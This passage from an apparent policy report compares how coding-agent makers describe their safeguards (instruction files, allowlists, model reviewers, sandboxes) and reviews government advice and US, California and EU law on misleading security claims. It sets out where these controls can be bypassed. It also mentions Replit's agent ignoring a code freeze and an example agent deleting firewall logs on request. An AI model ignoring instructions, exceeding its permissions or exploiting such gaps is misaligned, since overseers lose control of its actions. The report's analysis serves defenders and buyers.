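The makers that discuss written instructions agree that they don't guarantee how an agent will behave. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces permission rules, whereas a prompt or a project's instruction file affects only what the model tries to do. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* states that instructions "aren't an enforcement boundary". Zed tells users that an instruction not to edit certain files is often enough, but that it is not a guarantee and offers very little protection against prompt injection. The code freeze that Replit's agent ignored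 was an instruction of this kind.

Command lists rely on ordinary code to check commands, but an agent may still get around them. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's rules for blocking a command. Such a rule matches the text of the command, and an agent can start the same program in more than one way. A rule that blocks a whole tool is stronger and counts as capability removal in this report, because Claude Code removes the tool from what the model can see.

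A rule can also do less than its name suggests. In VS Code, setting a command to "false" makes the editor ask for approval but doesn't block the command. In Copilot sessions, the software can approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it checks the user's rules, so the user may not see a prompt.

Cursor offers an allowlist mode for people who want "deterministic behavior". But Cursor's *Agent Security* describes all of Cursor's run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a deterministic check can still be wrong.

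### Models that approve actions

In four of the products, a model can approve actions in place of the user, and none of the makers presents this as a boundary. Anthropic calls auto mode's classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer for Codex as "not a deterministic security guarantee". A July 2026 version of Cursor's *Run Modes* had the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". Microsoft warns that VS Code's model-based review can make mistakes.

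These warnings are honest, but a buyer can't learn from them how often the reviewer fails. Anthropic and OpenAI have published test results elsewhere, but Cursor and Microsoft give no miss rate in the documentation compared here.

OpenAI also explains how users can accidentally weaken its reviewer. The reviewer judges only actions that need approval, so it doesn't check commands that users' own rules already allow to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

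### Sandboxes and their defaults

Makers are more confident about their sandboxes because the operating system enforces them whatever the model does, as Zed's *Sandboxing* states. But products differ in how much the sandbox covers and whether it is on.

| Product | Is the sandbox on by default? | Network access from the sandbox by default | What can run outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | New sites need approval | File and web tools, connectors and some helper programs |
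| Codex on the user's computer | Yes | Blocked | Actions that the user or the reviewer approves |
| Cursor in its recommended mode | Yes, for commands that work inside it | Open to a built-in list of developer sites | Connectors, web requests and commands that need more access |
| Copilot in VS Code | No, the user turns it on | Open | Built-in file tools and other tools |

Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces, but warns that it "is not a complete isolation boundary". The sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic considers it insufficient by itself for fully unattended work. For such work, Anthropic recommends putting the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the sandbox.

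OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* uses the phrase "security boundary" only for a container that the user supplies. OpenAI also describes one clear case of capability removal. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, the system makes stored secrets available during environment setup and deletes them before the agent starts.

Microsoft offers the VS Code sandbox as a preview on macOS and Linux and as an experiment on Windows. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes the sandbox from a virtual machine and from the boundary between user accounts. The sandbox leaves outbound network access open, so users who want it to keep data from leaving the machine need to change a second setting. GitHub is stricter with Copilot's cloud agent, which has a firewall on by default and a temporary environment for each session.

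By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a required component isn't installed, or if the user runs it on Windows outside a Linux subsystem. A company can change a setting so that Claude Code won't start in these cases, and Anthropic provides a short test that shows whether the sandbox is working.

Claude Code and Cursor can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the user or the auto mode classifier normally has to approve the retry, but if a rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Administrators can turn these retries off. Otherwise, the sandbox's deterministic limit can depend on a person's attention or a classifier's judgement.

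Deployers sometimes explain these gaps more plainly than makers do. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The university adds that Claude Code starts with no file restrictions configured, so the agent could reach protected university data on a staff member's computer.

### Whether makers promise repairs

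Microsoft lists which bypasses it will fix, but none of this documentation includes a similar list. Cursor promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within five business days and to email all users about critical incidents, but it doesn't say there which reports will lead to a fix.

A maker may still repair a control that it describes as best-effort. Cursor had warned users that its allowlist was "not a security guarantee" and that bypasses were possible. A researcher reported a bypass in August 2025. According to danusminimus's *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, Cursor identified a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. Customers could have used published criteria to judge whether to expect that fix, though they couldn't have used Microsoft's to predict how long it would take.

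### Controls that looked stronger than they were

In June 2026 Anthropic told users that Claude Code strictly confined writing to the project folder, "creating a clear security boundary". In the same passage, it said the agent could write elsewhere with explicit permission, so the boundary depended partly on how the user answered a prompt. It also described a "command blocklist" that blocked certain web-download commands by default.

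By August Anthropic had removed the phrase "clear security boundary" and limited the claim to Manual mode, in which the user approves actions. It now said that Claude Code didn't approve the download commands automatically, and that users had to add a rule to block them entirely. Anthropic gave no reason for the changes, which came as it made auto mode the default on several plans.

The new description is more accurate. But a company that wrote its policy from the June version would have had to reread the page to learn that it might need another rule.

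A Cursor user reported a different problem in the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*. The settings displayed a list of approved commands, which suggested that Cursor would ask before running anything else, but Cursor ignored the list in sandbox mode. Someone replying acknowledged that the interface was confusing and offered a workaround. Another user complained that an agent could mess up their local work even without network access.

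Cursor's *Run Modes* records that the company merged its sandbox mode into the allowlist mode in May 2026. The merger simplified the choice of modes, but the changelog doesn't connect it to the complaint.

### What governments tell deployers

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on agents (CISA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access.

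The agencies warn against depending on prompts, though they don't rank safeguards. They write that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". They still recommend explicit rules about what an agent must not do, combined with constraints the agent can't override.

Their advice on permissions is stricter and amounts to least privilege and complete mediation, with credentials for high-impact actions issued only when the agent needs them. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can install security updates. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

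Isolation is meant to limit the damage when something else fails. The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems and preventing agents from changing their own logs. They also recommend that a person approve actions such as deleting critical records, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. For the shop, that would mean a member of staff must approve every deletion.

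The agencies recommend that systems fail safely, with the agent stopping when the situation is uncertain, but some product defaults conflict with this advice. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't fail safely unless someone changes the setting. Codex's automatic reviewer follows the advice by blocking an action if the review fails or times out.

The advice isn't binding, and deployers could struggle to follow all of it because the agencies make well over a hundred recommendations and give little indication of which matter most. In general, the agencies want deployers to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

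### Deceptive claims under US law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, set out three conditions for deception:

1. A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably.
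3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC can find a claim deceptive even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. A sincere promise that the shop's agent "can't delete customer records" could therefore be deceptive if only the system prompt prevented deletions. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a seller that never tested its block on deletions could fall short of that standard even if the block worked. Accurate fine print also doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline.

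The FTC has applied these rules to security claims before. In 2020 it alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent anyone except the participants from accessing a call, but had provided weaker protection by holding keys that could have given Zoom access. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapon scanners, of making false claims about what its scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, so the FTC can protect organisations as well as individuals.

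The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena doesn't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

The FTC usually acts after a claim has misled people. Even when it wins, it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek penalties if the company breaks a later order. The ban on deception also doesn't require companies to publish failure rates. A vague phrase such as "highly isolated" is harder to challenge than a specific promise, so cautious companies have a reason to be vague.

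### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks.

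Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not mislead people about whether they do. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Covering internal use matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened in internal tests. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these developers.

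The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a test sandbox could contain a dangerous model might therefore count, but one about the shop's customer records almost certainly wouldn't.

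SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a lab that carefully tested a sandbox and missed a flaw, but it might not protect one that said a network was closed without checking, even if its staff believed it. SB 53 is therefore more forgiving than the FTC's rule on deception, under which an honest mistake can still be a violation.

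The law protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations. Their reports could reveal failures that outside assessors can't see, such as managers ignoring a warning.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements by other means.

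The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model that describes its safeguards and their limitations. This comes closer than the American laws to requiring the description a buyer needs.

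But the buyer may never see it. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken a safeguard if published. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering its requests with misleading information.

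The code also applies to models, but many of an agent's safeguards are part of the product built around the model. A company that puts another developer's model into a shop assistant usually has no duties under the code, even if it chooses the agent's tools, sandbox and permissions. The model developer's report could describe the model accurately but omit a login that lets the assistant delete records.

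The shop's contract could require the seller to name each boundary, fix flaws within a set time and give notice before changing a default.
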